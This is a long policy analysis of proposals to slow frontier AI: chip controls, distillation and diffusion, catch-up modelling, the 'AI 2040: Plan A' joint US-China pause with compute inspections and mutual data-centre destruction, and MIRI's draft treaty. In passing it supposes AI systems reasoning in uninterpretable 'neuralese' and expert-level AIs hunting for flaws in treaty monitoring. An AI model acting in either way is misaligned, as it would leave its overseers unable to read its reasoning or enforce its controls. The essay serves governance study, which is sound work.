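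He wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of development, and governments to seek coordination with China, but he isn't asking for a halt. He urged Washington not to sell advanced chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He wanted the lead to be "as large as possible".

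According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. A longer lead would therefore allow a longer slowdown. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei repeated the point in late November, saying stricter controls would give companies room to develop their models more carefully.

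Amodei's limit is correct if Chinese laboratories learn nothing from American ones, but too strict if 80 percent of their progress comes from diffusion. With that much diffusion, the formula for catch-up time implies that a leader who started six months ahead and worked at half speed for two years, a delay of one year, would keep about 40 percent of its capability lead. A six-month lead might therefore be enough for the extra year Amodei wants, though America would then have much less time to halt in an emergency.

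### Chip controls compared with limits on copying

Gan calculates how much different policies would lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up, which is 12 months in his main scenario. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a rough stand-in for chip controls, raises it to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion, which represents better security against copying, raises it to 14.9 months.

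Security appears to add about twice as much time because the comparison uses a 50 percent cut for security and a 25 percent cut for the other measure. Small cuts of equal size have about the same effect when the catch-up time is twice the lag, as it is here. Gan finds that a 10 percent cut in either own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

Which cut helps more depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. The table applies the catch-up formula to a follower six months behind. The formula assumes constant research speed, so its results are somewhat higher than those in Gan's full model.

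| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | If own research halves | If diffusion halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 6.9 months | 12.3 months | 7.4 months |
| 50 percent | 8.3 months | 13.2 months | 9.7 months |
| 80 percent | 12.1 months | 16.5 months | 16.5 months |
| 90 percent | 15.4 months | 19.6 months | 22.7 months |

Making copying harder has little effect on a follower that copies little. Gan's scenario puts the copied share at 81 percent, but nobody has measured it. If the true share is closer to half, cutting the follower's chip supply by a given percentage hurts it more than cutting its copying by the same percentage.

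They are also harder to apply, because research speed falls more slowly than compute. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, Washington would have to remove about 44 percent of China's compute to slow its research by a quarter, and three-quarters to slow it by half. Smuggled and rented chips supplied an estimated half of the compute Chinese laboratories could use at the end of 2025. Losing all of these chips would slow the laboratories' own research by about 30 percent, which would add about two months to the catch-up time in the 80 percent case.

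However, Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is a capability lag, and the same formula gives different results for that lag while both countries keep developing AI. If China lost every smuggled and rented chip but diffusion continued as before, a six-month lag would grow to only about six and a half months. Even if Chinese laboratories did no research, the lag would settle at about seven and a half months, because they would keep copying new American advances. If China lost those chips and diffusion also fell by half, the lag would reach about 10 months after a year and eventually 13. A 24-month lag would require cutting diffusion by about three-quarters.

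The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible, but on these assumptions most of the gain would come from limits on copying. Diffusion also includes published research and the movement of staff, which a crackdown on distillation would not affect, so halving diffusion would be difficult. Chip controls might also reduce distillation, since Anthropic points out that a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to distil a model effectively.

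These results also support a better argument for combining controls with a slowdown than the one Anthropic makes. If China loses its smuggled and rented chips, its lag grows by about 8 percent, but the time it needs to catch up grows by almost 20 percent. While America keeps advancing, Chinese laboratories can make up for missing chips by copying. Once America stops, they have to rely more on their own research, which needs chips. Controls therefore help a country more if it plans to slow down than if it plans to keep racing.

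### Spending the lead on safety or on racing

A longer lead doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. A government that gained six months on China could slow down for six months, or it could let its companies continue at full speed and keep the larger lead.

In Gan's estimates, most of the safety benefit of slowing the follower comes from America using the extra time to extend its halt. With a twelve-month American halt, the risk of catastrophe in the scenario is 29 percent. Halving diffusion lowers it to 25 percent if the halt stays at twelve months, and to 18 percent if America extends the halt for as long as its lead allows. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lowers the risk to 28 percent with the twelve-month halt and 24 percent with the longer one.

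In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require companies to slow down. The government could block a company from training or using a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without corresponding progress on safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.

The waiting period is a mild version of the AI Futures Project's proposal to let companies use only older models for AI research. Gan estimated that the full proposal would raise the total risk. A delay of two or three months would probably do less harm, but it would also gain less time.

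Anthropic has begun to slow down voluntarily, though not by much. InfoCom reports that Anthropic moved the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. The company also plans to try a 14-day wait before using a new model in research, far shorter than the wait it wants the law to require. The shorter wait makes commercial sense, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

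In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Anthropic would keep its lead if every developer had to slow down by the same amount. Chip controls would also weaken Chinese competitors, whose cheaper models threaten to take customers from Anthropic.

This is a better reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's case for controls than of its case for slowing down. Stricter controls on China would cost the company very little, while postponing its next model shortly before a share sale could cost it a lot. Karpf accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is sincere, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei also admits that there is a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole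 field. A growing American lead could likewise speed up AI development if China responded by investing more.

### Distrust and China's aims

Amodei wants China's cooperation, but many of his critics think his treatment of China makes it less likely. The state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The newspaper also argued that shutting China out would make losing control of AI more likely. That could be true if laboratories without access to foreign research repeated mistakes that others had already learned to avoid.

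In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a 2026 letter in The Straits Times, a freelance policy adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. The adviser concedes that the study covered the public, not the leaders who would negotiate. The adviser also objects mainly to Amodei's language, which he could change without dropping his support for the controls.

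Bauschard raises a more serious problem, which is that the large American lead Anthropic treats as a safety margin might push Beijing to act while it still can. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. If so, the 24-month lead that Anthropic considers safest could be the most dangerous to build. A slowdown would reduce this danger only if Beijing could see that it was real.

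Others doubt that China is in the race that Anthropic describes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to an American belief that the first country to build something like human-level AI will win outright. Rendall and colleagues found little sign that Beijing was racing towards superintelligence, and Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s suggests the same. Kyle Chan suggests that the 2022 controls surprised Beijing. If so, China's push for its own chips is partly a response to American policy, which on this view is helping to create the race that America fears.

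Anthropic replies that the Party has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips and wants China to be the leading AI power. But its paper also describes Beijing giving high priority to spreading AI through the economy and the state, which it could do with little interest in superintelligence. The evidence that China's leaders are pursuing superintelligence is weak. Commercial competition could still keep Chinese companies advancing if America stopped. But a government that isn't racing might accept limits on the most dangerous research more readily, because it would be giving up less of what it wants.

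### Controls as something to trade

Washington could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, or threaten to tighten them if China refused. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should push for a mutual one by threatening to throttle trade.

This conflicts with Amodei's plan, which is to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If Washington refuses to relax the controls whatever China does, it would be asking China to slow down while behind and to stay behind afterwards. Washington could still threaten new controls, but it would have less to offer.

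Controls are useful in a bargain only if China wants what they withhold. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s it could have had, so offering those chips again might not gain much in return. Better lithography machines or memory would probably interest it more, but selling machines would help China make chips for many years, and China could abandon its side of the deal at any time. Rented compute is safer to offer because Washington could withdraw it if China broke its promises.

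China can make threats too. Last year it agreed to keep exporting rare earths in return for lower American tariffs, NDTV reports, which suggests that trade restrictions can win concessions. Chan thinks Washington now has to "tread carefully" because Beijing could restrict these exports again. He adds that American data centres depend on many Chinese components, so a trade fight meant to slow China's AI could slow America's too.

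### The September summit

Trump hosted Xi on 24 September, twelve days after Amodei published his essay. Chinese officials had just condemned the essay, and the United States still restricted sales of its most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Axios reported that the two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the channel and continued to call for strict controls.

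Chip controls don't prevent talks. The two countries had already held their first AI dialogue in 2024, after Washington introduced the controls and then tightened them.

The summit is much weaker evidence about a pause. Reporting an incident doesn't require either country to give up any capability, and both benefit from avoiding a misunderstanding. A pause would require China to stop while it was behind. Less than two months after the summit, Washington restricted rented compute as well, and Beijing objected. Under these conditions, Beijing may be willing to discuss accidents but still refuse to pause.

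### Refusing to slow down

Trump agrees with Amodei that China mustn't catch up, but he thinks slowing down would help it do so. He called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His government prefers voluntary commitments, such as the accord on safety audits that he signed with leading technology executives in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) adds that he sees the industry as driving the stock market.

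There are reasonable arguments for his refusal. The US lead may allow a halt of only eight or nine months, American intelligence could miss an unreleased Chinese model, and delaying AI would also delay its benefits. But if the lead is too valuable to give up for safety, it is odd to risk it for Nvidia's sales. Trump approved the H200 for export to China, and until September his government had held back from harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia.

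Some Democrats think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a ban or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is well short of the two-thirds they would need to override a Trump veto of a law to slow AI. The chip bills have support in both parties and could pass sooner as part of the annual defence bill. Congress may therefore lengthen the American lead without requiring anyone to use the extra time for safety.

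## AI 2040: Plan A: a joint pause in which compute keeps growing

A country that slows down alone has to worry about how long its lead will last, but most of that worry goes away if its rival slows down too and can prove it. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026, a month before its proposals for an American slowdown. In the main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement. It describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

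In Plan A, the US and China hold back software but let hardware grow enormously. China's share of the world's compute more than doubles, and America's falls by more than half.

### From the deal to the restart

Scott Alexander helped write the scenario and summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). *AI 2040: Plan A* simply assumes that America makes wise choices, but it tries to show all other countries behaving realistically, which includes cheating when that benefits them.

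In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the United States and China make a deal in 2029. China agrees partly because it also fears losing control of AI, and partly because it is losing the race and prefers an enforced tie. The deal starts with a temporary halt while the two governments set up inspections.

The inspections are meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The governments start with new chips. Few companies design or make AI chips, so the governments order them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They then look for chips already in use. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC help to trace the rest. Plan A estimates that the search would find about 98.5 percent of the chips in use. Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, where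 the other side's auditors can monitor how companies use them. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop, and in the scenario it is ready in 2030.

The two countries also share their research. Companies have to publish their algorithms, though they can keep their models' weights secret. A joint body called the Consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on this part of the plan, describes this openness as the main way the countries work out what to regulate.

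From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models up to a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together and by the same amount. People everywhere can use these models. In 2035 the ceiling reaches the level of the best human experts, and the countries stop raising it. Companies then run millions and later billions of copies of these models, many of which work on how to make more capable AI trustworthy. The models stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. In 2040, once researchers are confident that this work has succeeded, governments give the AI the final say over dangerous decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, and development towards superintelligence resumes.

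During this "pause", the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo.

"AI 2040: Plan A" argues against slowing AI development much further, because it expects the deal to weaken over time. Alexander points out that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades but expired in 2026. Chips also get cheaper, so small groups could eventually train dangerous models on hardware that inspectors would never find.

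### Why hardware grows while software is held back

"AI 2040: Plan A" would restrict software instead of hardware mainly because of secret projects. An algorithm is information, so a secret laboratory can use a published improvement as soon as anyone else can. It can't get new chips as easily, because inspectors track them from the factory to the data centre. If most progress comes from adding chips, inspectors can see most of it.

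Adding chips may also be a safer way to make models more capable. A very large model can reason in text that people can read, while a smaller model with cleverer software might reach the same level by reasoning in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't interpret.

Hardware growth also makes hidden chips less important. The AI Futures Project told readers that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage in a world full of legal AI, though it might gain a lot if AI had been shut down.

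AI 2040: Plan A predicts that the publication rule will slow software progress by itself, since a company that has to give away its discoveries has less reason to pay for them. But a company could still profit from being the first to use a discovery. One author later agreed that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

That could be very hard. A reader of the scenario imagined an American agency with 200 staff hearing that a new Indian training method seems to make models smarter. By the time the agency has investigated and the president has raised the issue with other leaders, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. The reader thinks regulation could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress. This is a serious weakness in the plan, because counting chips is much easier than judging which training methods make a model more capable. Ten years of research at half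 speed would still produce five years' worth of improvements, and the Consortium would have to stop companies from using the dangerous ones.

### How far a secret project could get

In the version of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has some 200 million at the start of 2029, so the project has about 0.25 percent of the total. About half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so the project has about 0.5 percent as much compute as AI research worldwide.

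The half a million H100-equivalents that China hides in the scenario are fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project thinks China could hide more, according to the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of its members. The group is 80 percent confident that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. With 200 million chips in the world, that would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million, three times as many as in the scenario, though this doesn't allow for the chance that inspectors find the project later.

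One reader inferred from the scenario that the secret project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years for work that the open race would have finished in one. The authors replied that the project would have far too little compute.

The length of this delay depends on how strongly compute affects speed. The group expects a secret project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an AI-driven acceleration about five times faster. By that rule, the secret project would be about 11 times slower, so a year's work would take about 11 years. But if quadrupling compute only doubles the pace, as Gan assumes for research in general, the same work would take five and a half years, and the project could finish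 in the mid-2030s. Nobody has measured which rule is more accurate.

Secret projects don't seem to be the biggest danger to the plan, judging by estimates one of its authors gave in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the plan's reception by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The author put the chance that a secret project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent, and the chance that the deal dissolves or badly weakens by then at around 50 percent.

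### What happens to the compute gap

Tom Davidson gives the scenario's national shares of compute in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The United States has 80 percent of the world's installed compute before the deal, and China has 8 percent. By 2040, the United States has 35 percent and China has 20 percent. Davidson also calculates from the group's figures that the world's total compute grows about 10,000-fold over that period. The table sets the total before the deal at 100 units.

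| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Stock before the deal | Stock in 2040 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | 80 | 350,000 | 4,375-fold |
| China | 8% | 20% | 8 | 200,000 | 25,000-fold |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% | 12 | 450,000 | 37,500-fold |
| American to Chinese stock | | | 10 to 1 | 1.75 to 1 | |

America's stock still grows more than 4,000-fold, and the absolute gap between the two countries' stocks grows from 72 units to 150,000. But China's stock grows by a factor nearly six times as large as America's. We can't judge whether that is realistic from current forecasts of Huawei's output, because they end around 2030 and, in the scenario, robots build chip factories after that.

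A reader doubted that the world could add chips this fast, because investment, electricity and memory might run short. The authors answered that these bottlenecks are real but not tight enough to prevent the growth they describe. Growth could be slower if the temporary halt at the start frightened investors, but then there would also be less spare compute to worry about if the deal collapsed.

Other countries gain even more than China. They join the agreement in return for access to the models, a share of the wealth, and data centres on their territory. If they all sided with the United States in 2040, that group would have four times as much compute as China. If they all sided with China, that group would have almost twice as much as the United States.

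As long as the deal holds, the compute ratio affects how many copies of its models each country can run, and therefore how much research and production each can do. It doesn't determine who has the best models, because the same ceiling applies to both countries. The difference in output could still frighten the country that was behind. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, so after ten years the American economy is about nine times bigger relative to China's than at the start. In the scenario, the countries restrict the fastest growth to zones that they all monitor. A narrow compute gap may also help the deal last, since neither side would expect the other's growth to overwhelm it.

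It may also be necessary to get China to sign. Some of the critics in Mowshowitz's survey think China might accept equality with America but would reject a deal that kept it behind. Mowshowitz worries that America might refuse to grant equality, in which case no terms would satisfy both. The 1.75 to 1 ratio looks like a plausible compromise, but no one has negotiated it yet.

The narrower gap would matter much more if the deal broke down. Suppose America would have needed a year to get from expert-level AI to superintelligence with the compute it had before the deal. Suppose also that both countries start on the same day, put all their compute into the effort, and use the same software, which is plausible because companies have had to publish their algorithms. The group's rule that ten times the compute gives five times the speed then implies the following.

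| | United States | China | American lead at the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| With compute from before the deal | 1 year | 5 years | 4 years |
| With compute in 2040 | 25 hours | 37 hours | 12 hours |

China would have needed a four-year head start to finish first with the old stocks, but would need only half a day in 2040. These times are too precise to take literally, since some experiments can't be sped up just by adding chips. But the change in the compute ratio and the growth in total compute both shorten the American lead, and together nearly eliminate it.

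### The compute overhang

Davidson objects mainly to the growth in total compute. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with buildings made of dry tinder, which represents the compute overhang. If the fire gets in, it spreads much faster than it would have at first.

According to the group's figures, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after that. Davidson calculates that this growth makes the total 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The next table shows how long a year-long acceleration would take instead if the compute behind it had grown as fast as the world's total, under the group's rule and under Gan's weaker assumption.

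| Year the deal breaks | Growth in compute | Time by the group's rule | Time by Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4 days |

Under the group's rule, progress in 2040 would be about 600 times as fast. That number is uncertain even if the rule is right. The group's range for growth after 2033 implies that compute grows between 2,500-fold and 40,000-fold by 2040, which would make progress between 240 and 1,600 times as fast. But Davidson's objection doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even on Gan's assumption, governments would have days to deal with developments that would once have taken a year.

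Companies publish their new algorithms, including those the Consortium then bans, which adds to the problem because a country that left the deal could start using all the banned ones immediately. More companies and countries also get enough compute to attempt a very fast acceleration during the 2030s.

Davidson thinks this makes the pause less stable. If one secret project could produce superintelligence within a week, every government has to fear that another will try, which gives it a reason to try first. If the deal collapses, the race that follows is faster and more dangerous than the one the deal prevented.

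How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. Someone who thinks the current race is 99 percent likely to kill everyone has little to lose from a faster race later. Davidson contrasts this with a world where the risk of extinction is 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have kept AI from rapidly improving itself. In that world, the plan could supply that compute and cause the acceleration it was meant to control.

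Davidson also worries that China could easily win a new race. By 2040 it would have nearly caught up in compute, would know all the published algorithms, and would probably have reached the frontier of chip technology. It also has an industrial advantage over the United States. He fears that a Chinese win would lead to a single global dictator. Even so, he thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination, and he is sympathetic to it overall.

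Davidson would like versions of the plan that do more to preserve the current balance between the two countries. But a deal that kept the ratio at 10 to 1 would remove one of China's main reasons to sign. America could offer something else, such as a larger share of the economic gains, but China might not trust that offer if America kept most of the compute.

### Destroying each other's data centres

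"AI 2040: Plan A" addresses the overhang with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted message from the other country. If China finds that America has broken the deal, it destroys the American data centres and stops sending the messages. America can do the same to China.

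Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach. These reserves match what each had before the deal, so if both sides carried out the threat, the compute ratio would return to 10 to 1. One reader objected that Mongolia's whole electricity grid could power only about two of today's largest training runs. The authors replied that the countries would build new power stations along with the data centres.

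Davidson has three doubts about whether the threat would work. Inspectors might not detect a breach in time. If the acceleration takes a day and detection takes several, the cheater will have finished. Even if inspectors discover the breach halfway through, the cheater could copy its new models to a safe place before losing the data centres, and would start the next race ahead. It might also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but admits that inspectors would need much the same research to find and fix the flaws.

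He also doubts that a country could destroy its rival's data centres quickly enough. A cheating country would expect the attack, and could disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt enemy forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Keeping each country's military far from its own data centres would help. But enforcement gets more complicated if a third power catches up. If Europe had some data centres within reach of America and others within reach of China, America alone couldn't stop a European breach, and China might be helping Europe.

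Davidson's biggest doubt is whether a government would actually punish a cheater. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first and suffer retaliation. In Plan A, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheater, because the cheater could destroy its data centres in return. The threat also has to cover most of the physical economy, because a cheater that still had its chip factories could soon replace its lost chips, and one that still had its robots could soon replace the factories. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, and industry would have far more to lose here. A government that took a few days to decide could act too late.

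The cold-storage chips make the threat less credible when China has to carry it out. If America cheated and China responded as agreed, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. Davidson notes that this would probably reduce China's chance of winning the race that followed. Destruction would restore America's old advantage, so China has a weaker reason to punish America than America has to punish China. An American president who disliked the 1.75 to 1 ratio might see a breakdown as a way back to 10 to 1, although both countries would lose most of the economy they had built since the deal.

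Both governments would carry out the threat only if they still believed that a very fast acceleration was likely to end in disaster. Davidson worries that this makes the threat too fragile, since presidents will change and popular support for a pause may wane. He suggests that reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb the data centres automatically if they detected a breach. Governments could then not hesitate, but a single false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

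### The authors' replies

The group accepts that the overhang is a problem. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests writing a scenario that holds back AI mainly by limiting compute, which it says would be easier to enforce than the published plan. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one author included such a plan among roughly five that could compete with Plan A.

Davidson leans towards starting with a freeze on hardware, because governments could add chips later if the freeze turned out to be a mistake, whereas undoing a buildup would mean destroying very expensive data centres and factories. AI 2040's main concern about relying on software for progress is still that secret projects could copy it. Davidson thinks companies could reduce this risk by improving security and favouring algorithms that work only with very large amounts of compute.

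The reader who wondered why a secret project would take so long also asked whether America would have "burned" its entire lead by the end of the pause. The AI Futures Project replied that this is true only if inspectors can't detect a secret project once it is running. It expects that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring of data centres will have made governments very confident that no such project exists. It also thinks inspectors would very probably find a project of that size without the new technology, though it is less sure.

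This reply makes the lie detectors sound more certain than they are. In the same discussion, an author put the chance that they would exist in this scenario at about two-thirds and said the case for Plan A doesn't depend on them.

More importantly, the reply is about secret projects, but America could also lose its lead openly. Even if nobody cheats, America would go from having ten times China's compute to less than twice as much, and Chinese laboratories would get every published algorithm. The reader made a similar point in a follow-up, asking whether a collapse would leave dozens of laboratories able to build superintelligence instead of one or two. America may not need its old lead if the deal lasts until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. But the group thinks the deal is about as likely as not to collapse before then, and America would regain its compute advantage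 only if the two countries actually destroyed each other's data centres. Even then, China would keep the algorithms and the chip technology.

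## Freezing hardware: MIRI's draft agreement

Plan A holds back software while the world's compute grows about 10,000-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has drafted an agreement that restricts both software and hardware. Its governance team published the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025 and later revised it. The team wants the halt on superintelligence development to last until researchers know how to build it safely, which the team thinks could take decades.

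MIRI's draft agreement would stop large training runs and research into better chips, but factories could keep making today's chips under inspection. The United States and China would have to negotiate a production limit, which would determine whether the number of chips could keep growing.

### The limits on training, chips and research

The draft limits training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use.

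| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

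Owners would have 120 days to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site where inspectors can monitor it. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s need a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, while 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ in less than three hours. The revised text also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Huawei's customers would reach this limit with much less computing power than Nvidia's would, because twelve Ascend 950PRs exceed it but calculate only about as fast as six H100s.

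Registration would start with the largest clusters. MIRI expects those above 10,000 H100-equivalents to be registered on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth. It doesn't expect clusters of about 16 H100-equivalents to be registered until the second year, long after the 120-day deadline.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, let developers train it across many small sites, or improve AI chips or how they are made. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

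### Oversight of chip factories

Inspectors would follow chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the production of high-bandwidth memory and processors, and with later steps such as packaging, because few companies do this work. The agreement would need Taiwan's cooperation, since Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the processors. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

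The rules for selling AI chips are much looser than the rules for selling the machines that make them. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, so either country could block them. The authors worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Its factories could keep supplying new chips long after the few years for which any one chip is useful.

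The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing enough for replacements and "modest expansion". Scher and colleagues considered banning production or destroying existing chips, because a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. But they decided that the benefits of using today's AI were worth keeping the chips.

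### Countries that stay out or leave

A country that stayed out of the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members. Members would also need permission to sell it ordinary chips made on 28-nanometre or finer processes. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless members decided to stop that too.

If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could be effective without every country. It would still have to include both the US and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the US and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years.

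A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, the other members could attack its AI projects. Members could also use force against each other, so China and America would each accept that the other might strike its data centres after a serious breach.

### Does it matter who has more chips?

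While the agreement holds, extra chips don't help a country train a better model. DeepSeek could reach its training limit in about 19 days with the cluster it used for V3, and an American company with a hundred times as many chips would have to stop at the same limit.

Chips would still determine how much each country could use its existing models. On the assumptions used earlier, America's stock of chips was roughly 7.5 times China's at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips but not rented ones. America could therefore run many more copies of its models for business, science or the armed forces, and its best models would also be better than China's.

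The lag in models might shrink a little, because the draft would still allow some distillation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. If each of the 10,750 examples in the Shanghai project had 10,000 tokens, training a model with 32 billion parameters on them would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one five-hundredth of the limit below which training needs no approval. Chinese laboratories could keep learning from existing American models, but there would be no new ones.

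If the agreement ends, the gap in chips would matter again. A country that left lawfully would have no large clusters, but one that wanted to race would probably keep its clusters. With 7.5 times as many chips, America would advance about 2.7 times as fast as China under Gan's assumption about returns to compute, or about four times as fast under the AI Futures Project's rule. American companies would also restart with better models.

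The ratio might not stay at 7.5 to 1, because chips wear out. After a while, each country's stock depends only on the chips it has added during the agreement. The table assumes that chips last five years. Its two cases without limits keep Nvidia's and Huawei's output at Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, and count Nvidia's chips as American unless China buys them.

| Rule for new chips | America adds each year | China adds each year | Ratio of stocks after five years |
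|---|---|---|---|
| Each country replaces only its worn-out chips | 2.8 million | 370,000 | 7.5 to 1 |
| No limit, and no sales to China | 23 million | 880,000 | 26 to 1 |
| No limit, and China buys a fifth of Nvidia's output | 18.4 million | 5.5 million | 3.4 to 1 |
| Equal quotas | 1 million | 1 million | 1 to 1 |

The draft would be compatible with any of these outcomes, so it wouldn't necessarily lock in China's disadvantage in the number of chips. It would come much closer to locking in China's disadvantage in making them, because America could veto sales of better chipmaking machines and the research limits cover advances in manufacturing.

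Article VIII, which sets those limits, doesn't specify whether copying technology that already exists elsewhere counts as an advance. If it does, China would have to give up its attempt to build an EUV machine. If it doesn't, a freeze lasting decades would give China time to catch up with TSMC.

### Would China sign?

China would get a good deal from the draft. It would have the same veto as America, and medium-sized American training runs would need approval from its inspectors. It could buy chips with a presumption of approval, and American models would stop improving. For a country that expects to lose the race, this could be better than continuing to compete.

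Beijing would find the limits on manufacturing much harder to accept. In November a foreign ministry spokesman called American chip controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that he warned against a "technological iron curtain" in December. He was objecting to restrictions that Washington imposes alone, and Beijing might see a treaty it had negotiated differently. But an American veto over chipmaking machines would preserve one of the restrictions that have held Chinese industry back most.

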